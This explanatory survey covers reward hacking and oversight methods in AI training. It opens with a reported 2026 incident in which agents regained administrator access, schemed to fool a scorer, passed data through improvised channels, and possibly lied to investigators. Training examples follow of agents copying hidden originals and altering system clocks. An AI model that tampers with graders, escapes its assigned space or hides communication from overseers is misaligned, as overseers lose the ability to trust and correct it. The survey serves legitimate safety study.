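OpenAI reports that in another episode, on July 19, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to part of its own research systems, using material they found that earlier agents had left behind. Such access could help an agent reach its grader, but gaining it is not itself tampering with a score. Wijk and colleagues did not examine this episode, so this account relies only on OpenAI's report.

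The investigators' own conclusions may also be less reliable because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did much of the analysis. They used it because the records were far too long for three people to read. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The large numbers and the overall course of events are probably reliable, because they can be checked against the messages. Summaries of what motivated particular agents are less reliable.

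### What the training had rewarded

OpenAI, unlike the investigators, studied how the behaviour arose. It used AI to search millions of past training and evaluation runs, and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the research model. Most of the cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a project. Attempts to explore computer systems outside the task also became more frequent during at least one of these training runs.

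One example in OpenAI's report is close to the coding agent's situation. An agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It could only give the original inputs and observe the outputs. The agent found a way into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The copy earned a reward, so training made such behaviour more likely. In another case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice website that offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time there, and also earned a reward.

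An unmodified grader would still pass the copied software, so by that test the agent was gaming rather than tampering. But the agent had also learned that breaking out of its assigned space is rewarded. Gaming and tampering are less separate than their definitions suggest, because an agent that can reach the hidden answer may be able to use the same skills to reach the grader.

Since May, agents in training had also been leaving each other notes through the shared system used for the message board, after tasks they could not complete because files or internet access were missing. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents passing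 on data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

These are observations of past runs, not experiments, because OpenAI did not train a comparison model without the flawed rewards. They fit the controlled studies well. In both the runs and the studies, a model came across a shortcut, was rewarded for it and then took similar shortcuts more often.

### Reward-seeking and its rivals

In September 2026, after the incident, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* attributed the misbehaviour mainly to reward-seeking, as in the earlier argument about the grown bear. "Seeking" here means acting as if pursuing whatever training rewarded, whether or not the agent is conscious. Reward-seeking also leads agents to cooperate, because those with overlapping goals gain from communicating. Larger models that train for longer are better at finding actions that serve their goals,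 so Bengio expects such behaviour to become more severe unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

The agents' mistake about the scorer is the best evidence for this view. They already had the correct flag, and a habit of submitting correct flags would have led them to submit it. Instead, they changed their plans because of something they had read about how they would be scored. This comes close to the test that Beigi and colleagues' experiment lacked, since the agents adapted without any new reward. However, the agents pursued a passing mark on the tasks at hand, which fits a goal that ends with the task better than the very long horizon that Cohen and colleagues' argument for a takeover depends on.

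Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to reconcile with reward-seeking. Several ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused. Some had little to lose, because the agents organising the experiments looked for others that had little budget left or already expected to fail. But Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help each other, which OpenAI's training in teamwork could have produced. Agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions.

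*Imitation* is another possible source, and Bengio includes it in the explanation. Language models first learn to predict text written by people with goals, and they reproduce patterns that reflect those goals. People who face an unfair test together often help each other cheat, and a model could have learned that pattern before reinforcement learning began. Imitation may explain why the agents cooperated so readily, but it does not by itself explain why cheating increased during reinforcement learning.

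*Persistence* explains well where the trouble started. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with a larger reasoning allowance were also more likely to take part. This is partly because an agent that is stuck keeps running and has more time to come across the board. Persistence does not explain why the agents targeted the scorer instead of retrying the same task. It also doesn't really compete with reward-seeking as an explanation, because training that rewards only success will teach a model not to give up.

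A fourth explanation is *poor situational judgement*: a model pursues a legitimate task recklessly because it misjudges where the limits are or whether its surroundings are real. This fits the grid games, where models confused water with the goal, but it fits the July incident less well. The agents there recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and their instructions limited them to the intended flaw.

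Even so, the agents' behavior depended heavily on their situation. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from its coding product, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. Attempts to compromise other systems fell to less than 1% of their previous rate. A fixed drive for reward should be harder to suppress than this, unless the instructions also changed what the agents expected their grader to accept. The experiment cannot show whether they did, because OpenAI changed the instructions but told the agents nothing different about how they would be scored.

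## How far do better supervision and limits on optimisation help?

When developers notice a reward hack, they usually change the reward so that the hack no longer increases it, or change the instructions, as OpenAI tried after the July 2026 incident. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that such patching only works on behaviour people can detect. Other responses don't require anyone to find the exploit first. They limit how much training can change a model, leave the agent unsure of its objective, alter how it receives feedback, or help people judge its work.

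### Staying close to a reference policy

The penalty that keeps a chatbot near its starting point during training has a simple form. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the proxy reward for answer y to prompt x, and π is the policy in training. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

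π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

This policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that this amounts to Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the starting beliefs and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, training would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answers.

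This also explains the method's main weakness. The update treats every point of score as evidence that an answer is good, even points that come from a supervisor's mistake. Suppose the coding agent's look-up program appears once in 1,000 attempts and scores 5 points more than every other program, and the others all score the same. The best policy writes it 1.2% of the time with β = 2, 13% with β = 1, and 96% with β = 0.5. But a strong penalty also holds back real improvements. If a program deserves 2 extra points, its probability relative to its rivals rises by a factor of 55 with β = 0.5, but only 2.7 with β = 2.

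*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail at any strength if the errors in the score are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the chance that a program from the reference model scores more than t points too high is 1/t³. The reference model then produces a program that scores over a million points too high once in 10¹⁸ programs. A policy that produces one such program in every 10,000, and otherwise copies the reference model, raises its average score by at least 100 points. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.003, because it almost always behaves the same way. The customers gain nothing, since the other 9,999 programs are no better than before.

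If errors become exponentially rarer as they get larger (are "light-tailed"), the agent can't raise its score greatly by exploiting them while incurring only a small penalty. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if light-tailed errors are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. The smaller model's scores looked light-tailed on random text. The larger model's scores looked light-tailed on text written by a chatbot, but the result for random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model scored unusually highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring about enormous errors, but optimisation still lowered quality in Gao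 and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models depend on quality. For example, if a score is accurate for very good and very bad programs but noisy for middling ones, the highest scores will go to middling programs that the score happens to overrate.

### An imitation of people you trust

The reference policy is usually a learned imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent can stay close to such a policy and still do things the imitated people would never do.

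Cohen and colleagues' proof uses an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives simpler ones more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event happens, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. All past data fit the two equally well. Each extra bit needed to describe the variant halves its weight, but more data from before the event can't reduce that weight any further relative to the original. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives reward-maximising behaviour a small but nonzero probability, and the agent can switch to that behaviour with only a one-off increase in KL divergence. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and they prove that this happens extremely slowly.

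No real language model reasons like this, so the researchers also ran an experiment. A language model played a teacher, and its reward was how positive a student's replies sounded. The same model, without further training, played the student and served as the reference policy. The researchers capped the total KL divergence between the teacher and the reference policy over a conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the teacher learned to send empty messages, which led the student to send empty replies.

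The smaller limit was 10, which is enough to select a behaviour that the reference model shows once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. A separate AI judge preferred the original model's conversations about 85% of the time at this limit and 89% at a limit of 20. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations, because most of the divergence occurred when the teacher first went quiet. A developer who looks only at the average divergence per word could miss this. The experiment supports the claim that agents amplify simple behaviour from an imitator, but it does not test the part of the theory about unprecedented events.

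As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If any of these hypotheses gives an action zero probability, the penalty rules that action out. With high probability, requiring an agent to stay close to this imitator is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the actual person. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently.

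### Penalising where the agent ends up

Small changes in what an agent does at each step can add up to a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* illustrates this with a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. The controller learned to give slightly less insulin at each step, so its individual actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

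The paper therefore penalises changes in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. It also replaces KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which grows much faster when an agent does things that the reference policy almost never does. With r for the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, the paper proves that

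true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward. If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If the agent moves to χ² = 4 for a proxy gain of 1.1, the lower bound becomes negative and no longer guarantees an improvement.

The table gives the true reward in three simulations, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher numbers, meaning those closer to zero, are better.

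| What training used | Traffic control | Glucose control | Pandemic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy only | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The new penalty recovered most of the possible gain in two simulations but little of it in the third. These results are also optimistic, because for each method the researchers reported the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer who has only the proxy can't identify. The strength recommended by the theory depends on r, which the developer can't measure without the true reward. For a chatbot that answers single prompts, penalising occupancy is equivalent to penalising actions, and switching from KL to χ² raised the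 true reward only from 16.81 to 16.94. The reference model scored 16.37.

### Choosing at random from the good options

A *quantiliser* limits how strongly an agent optimises its score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the idea, which comes from MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as what a person might do, by their expected score, then picks at random from the top share q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or ten times if q is 10%.

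We can apply this to the company that chooses among noisy programs. One in 1,000 of these is a look-up program, which always gets the top score but has a quality of 0.

| The company picks at random from | Chance of picking the exploit | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.23 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 1.72 |
| Top 0.2% | 50% | 1.19 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

The best of these results is slightly better than the peak of about 1.6 that the company could reach by shipping the highest-scoring program. The limit on harm also holds for exploits that nobody has thought of. But the company must choose q without knowing how common or harmful the exploits are, and quality collapses if q is too small.

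MIRI notes that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If an agent applies a 10% quantiliser separately to each of ten decisions, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. The agent could instead treat a whole plan as one action, but it would then need a base distribution over complete plans.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far an action's true value can exceed its score. If the hidden part of the reward can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple games, using human demonstrations as the base. In every game they beat an agent that maximised the proxy, but they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of the three, including a pinball game that was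 the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilisers learned from limited samples of human play, which introduces errors that the theorem does not cover.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

All of these limits leave the agent pursuing the proxy. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues take a different approach in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), where the agent treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence about what they want:

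P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward, training environment) × P(true reward)

Suppose a designer trains a robot only on grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. An ordinary robot may treat the lava as harmless because the reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that is uncertain what the designer wants reasons that, with no lava in training, the designer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or deadly. If it plans cautiously, it therefore avoids the lava.

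In an *assistance game*, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine both try to achieve the person's objective, but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to explain why a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose an agent has a plan that it thinks is worth +10 to the person with a probability of 60% and −10 otherwise. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent proposes the plan and lets the person decide, the person will approve it only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, with U for the plan's value,

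E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

An agent never loses by deferring to a person who always decides correctly, and it gains by deferring whenever it is unsure whether its plan is good.

The argument weakens when people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly 5% of the time, deferring is worth 5.5, which is still far better than acting alone. But once the agent is more than 95% sure that the plan is good, it expects to do better by overriding the person. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent stops deferring once its confidence that the plan is good exceeds the probability that the person decides correctly.

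This is sensible if the agent's confidence is justified. But if the true objective is not among the ones it considers, or it misunderstands how people express their wishes, more data can make it confident in the wrong objective. It will then interpret an attempt to switch it off as a human error. Everitt and colleagues' warning that an agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative also applies here. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds that the approach needs accurate estimates of uncertainty, which are hard to get from neural networks.

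### Separating feedback from action

Uesato and colleagues propose *decoupled approval*, which keeps an agent from benefiting when it corrupts its own feedback. At each step, the agent picks one action to carry out and, independently, one to ask its supervisor about. The supervisor's answer changes only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

Suppose the agent can work, which earns an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 points to any feedback that arrives afterwards. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, the tampering adds an average of 5 points to its feedback, whichever action it asked about. Feedback on working then averages 6 points and feedback on tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to work.

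The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores its feedback, and the agent can push the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average apple score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty when a detector sees tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Learns from approval of each action | 18% | 13.4 |
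| Learns from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Receives feedback that it cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed. Most of the improvement came from *approval feedback*, in which the supervisor judges the long-term value of each action and the agent maximises only the immediate approval it receives. An agent trained this way tampers if it comes across the blocks, but has no reason to look for them. Decoupling then removed most of the remaining tampering.

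The approval in this experiment came from a network trained on the true reward, so the supervisor was far better informed than a person would be. The proof assumes that tampering changes all feedback equally. The proof fails if an action raises the feedback only for questions about that same action, for example when a coding agent rewrites its grader to reward rewriting the grader. Even when the method works perfectly, the agent learns to do whatever its supervisor mistakenly approves of.

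### Rewarding only plans that make sense to people

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) applies a similar idea to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to consider later rewards when choosing each step, whereas MONA trains it to maximise only rᵢ + aᵢ at step i. Here rᵢ is the reward for that step and aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent therefore gains nothing from preparing a later exploit unless the preparation itself looks useful to the overseer.

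Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had access to the same feedback and wrote better programs, though its measured reward was lower. The researchers had told the model to act like a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The experiment therefore does not show how much a normally competent model would gain.

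In a second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. When trained with MONA, the model made the same decisions regardless of nationality.

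In the third task, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera would end the episode when it detected the box going in. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could score with both, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the problem returned. The overseer therefore has to approve a step based on whether it looks good in advance, not on what it leads to.

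This requirement also limits performance, because an agent can't learn a good plan whose early steps look pointless to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. The coding agent could still write the look-up program, and a chatbot could still flatter its user.

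In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended trying better monitoring first. The July 2026 incident weakens that advice, because OpenAI's agents spent days preparing to fool a scorer. MONA might have discouraged such preparation during training, though nobody has tested it on comparable systems.

### Helping people judge

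MONA and decoupled approval both depend on a supervisor who can recognise a good action. An AI assistant that looks for faults could help raters do this. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. Evaluators preferred its criticisms of naturally occurring errors to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported some bugs that did not exist. People working with the model found about as many real bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

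An AI assistant can share the weaknesses of the model it checks. Wang and colleagues warn that when models and AI evaluators adapt to each other, they may develop shared blind spots instead of removing them.

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. In Wen and colleagues'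 experiment on a similar task, raters accepted more wrong answers from a single model after it learned to persuade, so having an opponent probably matters.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) supports this. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after talking to a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. An opponent can also supply missing context, which would help against arguments built from selected true facts, like those in Costello and colleagues' study of conspiracy theories.

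Debate may not help much beyond questions about a hidden text, where a debater can quote the passage that settles the matter. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. Debate again beat advice from a single model. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but on other tasks the results of this comparison were mixed. If neither debater can explain a flaw in terms the judge understands, the judge will still miss it.

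### Which response addresses which failure?

| Response | Gaming | Misled raters | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Slows exploits that are rare in the reference model | Little help with flattery that is already common | Weak if tampering adds enormous scores |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | Also limits exploits that build up over many steps | Same weakness as the KL penalty | Helps if the reference policy rarely reaches the scoring system |
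| Quantiliser | Caps how much more likely an exploit becomes | Same cap | Same cap, but it weakens over repeated choices |
| Uncertainty about the objective | Helps if the agent understands why the score may be wrong | Helps if the agent has a good model of the rater | Removes the reason to falsify evidence, on the same condition |
| Decoupled approval | No direct help | No direct help | Prevents it if tampering affects all feedback equally |
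| MONA | Prevents exploits that need preparation | Prevents misleading set-ups, but not a single misleading answer | Prevents plans to tamper later, but not tampering in one step |
| AI assistance and debate | Help if someone can point out the exploit | Their main benefit | No help if the agent controls the recorded score |

Several of these methods can be combined. With MONA, the judge assesses each step instead of a long plan, which is easier, and debate or an AI critic could help with each judgement. Decoupled approval could then protect the judgement as it is sent back to the agent. The combination would still fail where the judge and the AIs helping it all miss the same error. It also wouldn't undo the wider misbehaviour that can follow once a model has learned to cheat, which inoculation prompting is meant to reduce.

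An agent that is uncertain about its objective could in principle discount a mistaken rating instead of learning to get more ratings like it. But it would need a model of when its supervisors are likely to be wrong, and the ratings alone may not contain enough information to build one.

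## Can supervisors' errors be inferred as hidden variables?

Since the 1970s, statisticians have studied how to identify mistaken answers when several people answer the same questions and the correct answers are unknown. They treat the correct answers and each person's reliability as hidden variables, and estimate them together from who agrees with whom.

### Three raters

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge whether one of the coding agent's programs works. Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cleo are each right 60% of the time. Ana says the program works, but Ben and Cleo say it doesn't, so a majority vote would reject it.

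Assume the program had an even chance of working before anyone looked at it. If it works, the probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The answers are four times as likely if the program works, so the probability that it works is 80%, even though the majority said it doesn't.

Each independent answer multiplies the odds in its favor by the rater's accuracy divided by their error rate. This ratio is 9 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben or Cleo, so outvoting Ana would take six raters like Ben.

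If Cleo copied Ben, their two answers count as one judgement. The comparison is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 against 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the probability that the program works rises to 86%.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The calculation uses accuracies that a company would rarely know. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate them when the true answer is never available. The paper applied the method to medical records, where the people who record a patient's condition make errors. The model gives each rater a table with the probability of each reply for each possible true answer. It can therefore describe a rater who recognises nearly all working programs but also passes many broken ones.

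The estimation goes in a circle:

1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Calculate each rater's error rates as if the guesses were correct, and how common each true answer is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each true answer for every item, as in the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, counting each item in proportion to its probabilities.

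In symbols, step 3 is

P(truth is t | ratings) ∝ πₜ × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

where πₜ is how common the true answer t is, and C₁(t, y₁) is the probability that rater 1 replies y₁ when the truth is t. This is an example of the *expectation-maximisation* or EM algorithm. No round makes the observed ratings less probable, but the process can settle on a solution that is better only than its close neighbours.

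Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rate 1,000 programs, half of which work, and each of them is equally accurate on working and broken ones. On average, their answers will look like this:

| Who disagrees with the other two | Programs | Chance that this rater is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 340 | |
| Ana | 180 | 80% |
| Ben | 240 | 10% |
| Cleo | 240 | 10% |

The algorithm is given only the counts and must estimate the last column. Ana agrees with the majority on 820 programs, and Ben and Cleo on 760 each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 82%, 76% and 76%. With these figures, Ana has a 31% chance of being right when she disagrees with both Ben and Cleo. Weighting the answers by probabilities like this one changes the accuracy estimates to about 78%, 70% and 70%. By the sixth round, the algorithm rates Ana as slightly more likely to be right than Ben and Cleo when they both disagree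 with her. It then takes hundreds of rounds to get close to the true values of 90%, 60% and 60%, consistent with Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

A shortcut for this simple case shows why the raters' answers are enough to infer their accuracy. For a rater with accuracy p, let c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two independent raters agree at a rate of (1 + c₁c₂)/2. Ana agrees with Ben 58% of the time, Ana with Cleo 58%, and Ben with Cleo 52%, so the products of the c values for these pairs are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 respectively. Ana's c² is therefore 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which makes her c 0.8 and her accuracy 90%.

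But c could also be −0.8. The same ratings would result if Ana were right 10% of the time, Ben and Cleo were right 40% of the time, and every program that seemed to work were broken. Starting from a majority vote steers the algorithm away from this second solution because it amounts to assuming that raters are usually better than chance, which cannot be confirmed from the ratings alone.

### Sources on the web

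Websites contradict each other much as raters do. *Truth discovery* methods jointly estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) explains that these methods share the principle of trusting sources more when their claims are true and giving more weight to claims from trusted sources. One method, called Investment, divides each source's trust score among its claims. A claim's score grows slightly faster than the total trust it receives, and the method then divides that score among the sources that made the claim to update their trust scores.

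Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage of truth discovery over voting with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians. Two sources list Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace, and only Source 2 correctly lists Hawaii. Voting therefore gets Obama's birthplace wrong, while truth discovery gives Source 2 more weight and gets all six right.

However, the six answers alone do not justify that result. Sources 2 and 3 agree on three politicians, each agrees with Source 1 on one other, and all three differ on the last. The pattern of agreement is therefore the same for Sources 2 and 3, so it cannot show which of them is right. A method would need more answers, or some outside reason to trust Source 2.

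### When raters make the same mistakes

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that raters make their errors independently once the true answer is fixed. If Cleo secretly copies Ben, they agree 100% of the time instead of 52%. The shortcut then gives Ben and Cleo, the two weaker raters, an accuracy of 100% and Ana only 58%. When the company knew about the copying, by contrast, accounting for it raised the probability that Ana was right.

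*SmartMTD* (Fang, 2017) builds graphs of the relations between sources to detect malicious agreement and estimate reliability more precisely. This can help when only some sources copy others, because the copiers stand out.

Comparing raters with each other doesn't reveal a bias they all share. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all judge a program by whether the agent's summary sounds convincing. They judge this correctly 95% of the time, but even if they always did, they would be right about whether the program works only 60% of the time. Each pair of raters agrees on about 90% of programs, from which the method estimates that each rater is 95% accurate, when their real accuracy is 59%. The hidden variable it has correctly inferred is whether the summary sounds convincing, not whether the program works.

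More ratings of the same kind would only make the company more confident in the 95%. Running a few dozen of the programs would expose the problem, and would also rule out the opposite interpretation, that every rater is usually wrong. The statistical method needs only a small number of verified answers, but someone has to be able to verify them.

### Trust in the training of language models

Developers usually combine several people's preferences into one label. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out that standard training then treats a 3-to-2 vote the same as a unanimous one. They apply Dawid and Skene's method to comparisons between two chatbot answers, with a tie as a third option. Their method drops the comparisons it infers to be ties and gives more weight in training to those on which reliable raters agree.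 They report that it outperforms standard methods on alignment benchmarks.

The weighting is cautious, since even complete disagreement only halves a comparison's weight. The method also adds reliability scores instead of multiplying odds. If Ana disagreed with Ben and Cleo, it would give Ana's side 43% and theirs 57%, although Ana is 80% likely to be right. The method works best for careless or inconsistent raters. If nearly all raters liked flattery, it would treat that preference as consensus and give it more weight.

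*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) estimates a trust value for each rater together with the reward. It modifies the Bradley-Terry formula, multiplying the difference in reward between two behaviours by the rater's trust value. If one behaviour is 2 points better, a rater with a trust value of 1 will prefer it 88% of the time, compared with 73% for a trust value of 0.5, 50% for 0, and 12% for −1. A negative value means the rater systematically reverses the labels, so the method can learn from that rater by flipping the answers.

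The mirror image occurs here too, with worse consequences. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the model fits people's choices equally well. But an agent trained on the reversed reward would pursue the opposite of what people want.

A rater can also be reliable about some things and not others. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, changes the same formula to allow for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than reward models from existing methods did. This is encouraging evidence that developers can correct for a known weakness, but they must already have a good idea of where their raters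 are weak.

### Modelling what the rater believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to explain a rating by working out what the rater thought had happened. They describe behaviour by its *features*, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security hole. People attach a value to each feature, and the rater's score and the true score use the same values:

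rater's score = Σ (believed strength of feature × its value)

true score = Σ (actual strength of feature × its value)

If the company knows what the rater believed, it can solve the first equation for the values and put them into the second. Suppose a rater gives 1 point to a valid program because they missed its security hole, and −4 points to a similar program whose hole they noticed. An ordinary reward model receives contradictory scores for the same features and might settle on the average of −1.5. A model that accounts for the oversight infers that validity is worth 1 point and a hole −5, and corrects the first program's score to −4.

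This only works because the rater noticed the second hole. Lang and Forré give an example in which the rater never detects a vulnerability. The feedback is then consistent with any value for vulnerabilities, including one that rewards them. They prove that the feedback cannot distinguish two sets of values exactly when both would produce the same scores from the rater. The correct reward can be recovered if the actual features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater has at some point believed were present. Roughly, this means the rater can often miss a type of flaw but must sometimes recognise it.

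The same reasoning would help with the empty log. If a company knew why the rater gives an empty log 0.8 points, it could infer that a working installation is worth 1 point and a failed one 0, and then score each installation by whether it worked.

The theory assumes that the company knows the rater's beliefs, that the rater gives exact scores, and that the values of features add up. The learned reward must also take the whole behaviour as input, including what the rater could not see. Lang and Forré relax the first assumption. The company can use a different model of the rater's beliefs, as long as that model can express every combination of true scores and ratings that the correct model can, and still leaves no ambiguity about the true scores.

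One proposal is to model supervisors' errors using the internal activity of a large AI model, which may already contain the features people care about. One version of the AI would represent what happened, and another what a person would believe happened. To get the second version, developers could ask the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, train it further, or use an earlier, less capable copy that might share the evaluator's blind spots. They would fit the values to this human-like version, then apply them to the version that represents what happened.

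Lang and Forré call the human-like version the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it. An AI told to think like a person may produce human-like answers while its internal activity still reflects what it knows. If the rater's only disadvantage is missing information, a simpler option is to train the reward model using only what the rater saw, so that it doesn't attribute the rater's approval to things the rater didn't know about.

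### A preference or a mistake?

Suppose a rater consistently gives higher marks to programs with long comments. The rater may value long comments, or may mistake them for a sign of quality. A company should respect a preference and correct a mistake, but the marks are the same in both cases.

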